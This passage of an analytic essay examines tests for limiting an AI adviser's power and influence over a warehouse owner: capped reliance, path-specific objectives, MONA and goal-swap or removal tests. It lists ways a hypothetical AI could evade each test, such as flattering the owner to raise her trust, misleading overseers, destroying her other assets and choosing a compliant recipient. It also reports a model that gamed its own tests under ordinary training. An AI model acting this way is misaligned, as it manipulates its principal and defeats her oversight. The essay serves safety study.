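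The building charge does not reward the AI for giving up control. Designers could refund part of it if an arrangement outside the AI's control capped the owner's reliance. If the refunded share were one minus the cap, a cap of 0.2 would give the AI an 80% refund, leaving a net charge of 0.16λ.

If the owner can't run the network herself and follows at most 20% of the AI's recommendations, the AI's chance of reaching the output target is 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.26, a gain of 0.16, so it stops building once λ exceeds 1. If she hires a good manager, the chance is 0.86, and building stays worthwhile up to a λ of 4.75. When λ is between 1 and 4.75, the AI builds the network only if somebody competent will take it over, so it has a reason to help her find a manager.

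The refund also takes away most of the influence of an honest adviser whose recommendations she would gladly follow every week, and she loses most of the benefit of its advice. If there is no manager, the network may never exist.

A cap on how much the owner relies on the AI doesn't limit its influence on other people. The AI could advise the new manager, or persuade a supplier to offer only the contracts it prefers. It could also get the important contracts signed before the cap took effect. Some institution also has to enforce the cap, and Oberman notes that the people in any such institution use AI themselves. If the company's compliance officer asks the same AI whether the owner has relied on it too much, the cap is no longer independent of the AI.

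### Removing the incentive to steer

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to train an agent so that it has no reason to influence certain parts of the world, instead of penalizing power. They call a part *delicate* if designers can't easily specify what they want for it and deliberate action could easily harm it. Political beliefs are one example, and the owner's trust in her AI could be another.

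Their agent evaluates each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have after some harmless default action:

$$\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\big[U(a,Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

Here $a$ is the action under consideration, $\bar a$ is the default action, $Z_{\bar a}$ is the course the delicate part would take after the default, and $U$ is the total reward. The action gets credit for all its effects except those it achieves by changing the delicate part.

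Suppose the warehouse AI gets a reward of 10 this month and 10 next month if it gives plain advice. If it gives flattering advice, it gets 9 this month, but the owner trusts it more, so it gets 14 next month. An ordinary agent prefers flattery because the total is 23 rather than 20. A path-specific agent calculates next month's reward as if the owner trusted it as much as she would after plain advice. Flattery is then worth 9 + 10 = 19, which is less than 20, so the agent gives plain advice.

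Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that wants ice cream. A long path earns it a reward of 1, because the ice cream melts on the way. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and takes the long path. But if the person falls into the river for another reason, the agent takes the short path.

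The warehouse AI could behave the same way. It would have no reason to make the owner more reliant on it, but it could still use any reliance she already had. If she had trusted it for years, it could keep telling her that this was a bad year to sell. Designers could treat her beliefs about the market as delicate too, but the AI would then have no reason to correct her when she was wrong. If the designers also treated her decisions as delicate, the AI would gain nothing from advice that worked by changing what she did.

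Removing an incentive also doesn't prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues applied their method to a simulated recommender system whose users grow more interested in whatever it shows them. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but didn't stop the drift. Even random recommendations caused some. The owner's trust could similarly grow just because the AI's advice was good.

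Designers must also know which effects pass through her trust. A good month in the warehouses raises both profits and her trust, and no experiment can give her the profits while leaving her trust as it would have been without them. Farquhar and colleagues point out that estimating such effects beyond a single step requires a simulation or extra assumptions. Choosing which parts of a person's mind to treat as delicate is also an ethical decision.

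A causal diagram can rule out some suspected motives. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes the outcomes an agent intends from those it has an incentive to control, meaning that the best policy could gain by controlling them. Both require a causal path from the agent's decision through the outcome to its reward. If no such path runs through the owner's trust, the AI has neither an intention nor an incentive to change that trust as a means to that reward. If there is a path, designers still have to find out why this particular AI gave the advice it did.

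In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) remove the incentive by making the agent short-sighted. Training rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be later. The overseer must not base that forecast on what actually happens afterward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has no incentive to control future states or future rewards, so the warehouse AI would gain nothing this Monday from having a more trusting owner next Monday.

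In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on good tests that it hadn't seen.

Under MONA, the AI still has an incentive to manipulate its overseer. If the owner approves each recommendation herself, MONA stops the AI from winning her trust to exploit later, but not from misleading her today. An independent overseer would help, though the AI might mislead that overseer instead. MONA also reduces performance, because the AI would not learn good strategies that the overseer couldn't understand. MONA's developers did not recommend using it in 2025, both for that reason and because they thought the risks from current systems were still limited.

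| Test | What it detects | What it misses | Honest help it penalizes or prevents | How an AI might respond | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building charge | New capacity, whoever holds it | Control of existing assets | Anything useful the AI builds | Rent, or have the owner build | Construction |
| Influence charge | Power held through advice | Influence the estimate leaves out | Good advice that people follow | Lose trust on subjects it doesn't care about | Construction using published measures |
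| Joint-power charge | Growth in what the pair can do | Control moving within the pair | Every useful handover | Destroy the owner's other assets | Published idea |
| Goal swap | Whose goals decide the asset's use | Wishes the AI has already changed | Decisions the owner willingly delegates | Supply a false model | Construction based on a published test for agents |
| Removal test | Dependence and hidden controls | Steering of a capable owner | Expert help she doesn't want to learn | Prepare for the drill | Construction |
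| Capped credit | Reliance above the cap | Earlier decisions and other people | Good advice above the cap | Work through the manager | Construction using a published safeguard |
| Incentive removal | Does not measure power; removes reasons to steer | Side effects and existing trust | Help that works by changing beliefs | Mislead the overseer, under MONA | Published methods |

### Choosing who receives the assets

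An AI that can choose the recipient can also use that choice to get around these tests. Under AUP, its best choice is someone who follows its advice about warehouses and refuses everything else. If a rule instead credited transfers whenever regular resets returned the recipient's reliance to its usual level, the AI would look for someone whose usual reliance was high.

Oberman's formula for the greatest reliance an AI can build within a session of τ rounds shows how much this matters:

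$$1-(1-\bar\eta)^{\tau-1}(1-\varepsilon_{\text{res}})$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{res}}$ is the person's reliance just after a reset, and $\bar\eta$ is the largest share of her remaining independence that one message can remove. With 15 rounds and $\bar\eta=0.01$, an owner whose reliance starts at zero can reach only 0.13. Her trusting nephew starts every session at 0.6 and can reach 0.65, so the AI would do better to persuade her to put the network in his name.

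The removal test would lead the AI to choose a different person, perhaps a logistics expert who has always wanted to run a huge network. He could operate, redirect or sell the warehouses without help. The AI wouldn't need to influence him, because he would expand the network anyway.

Suppose the AI hands control to an expert it chose for sharing its goal. A simulation that swaps the AI's goal only after the handover would count this as a genuine transfer, since the expert really does decide. If the swap came before the choice, an AI with the goal of selling would have chosen someone who wanted to sell, so the test would show that the outcome depends heavily on the AI's goal. Designers should therefore start the simulation before the AI picks a recipient or, more simply, not let it pick one. Even then, the owner might ask the AI to recommend a manager for the network, which would let it influence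 the choice.
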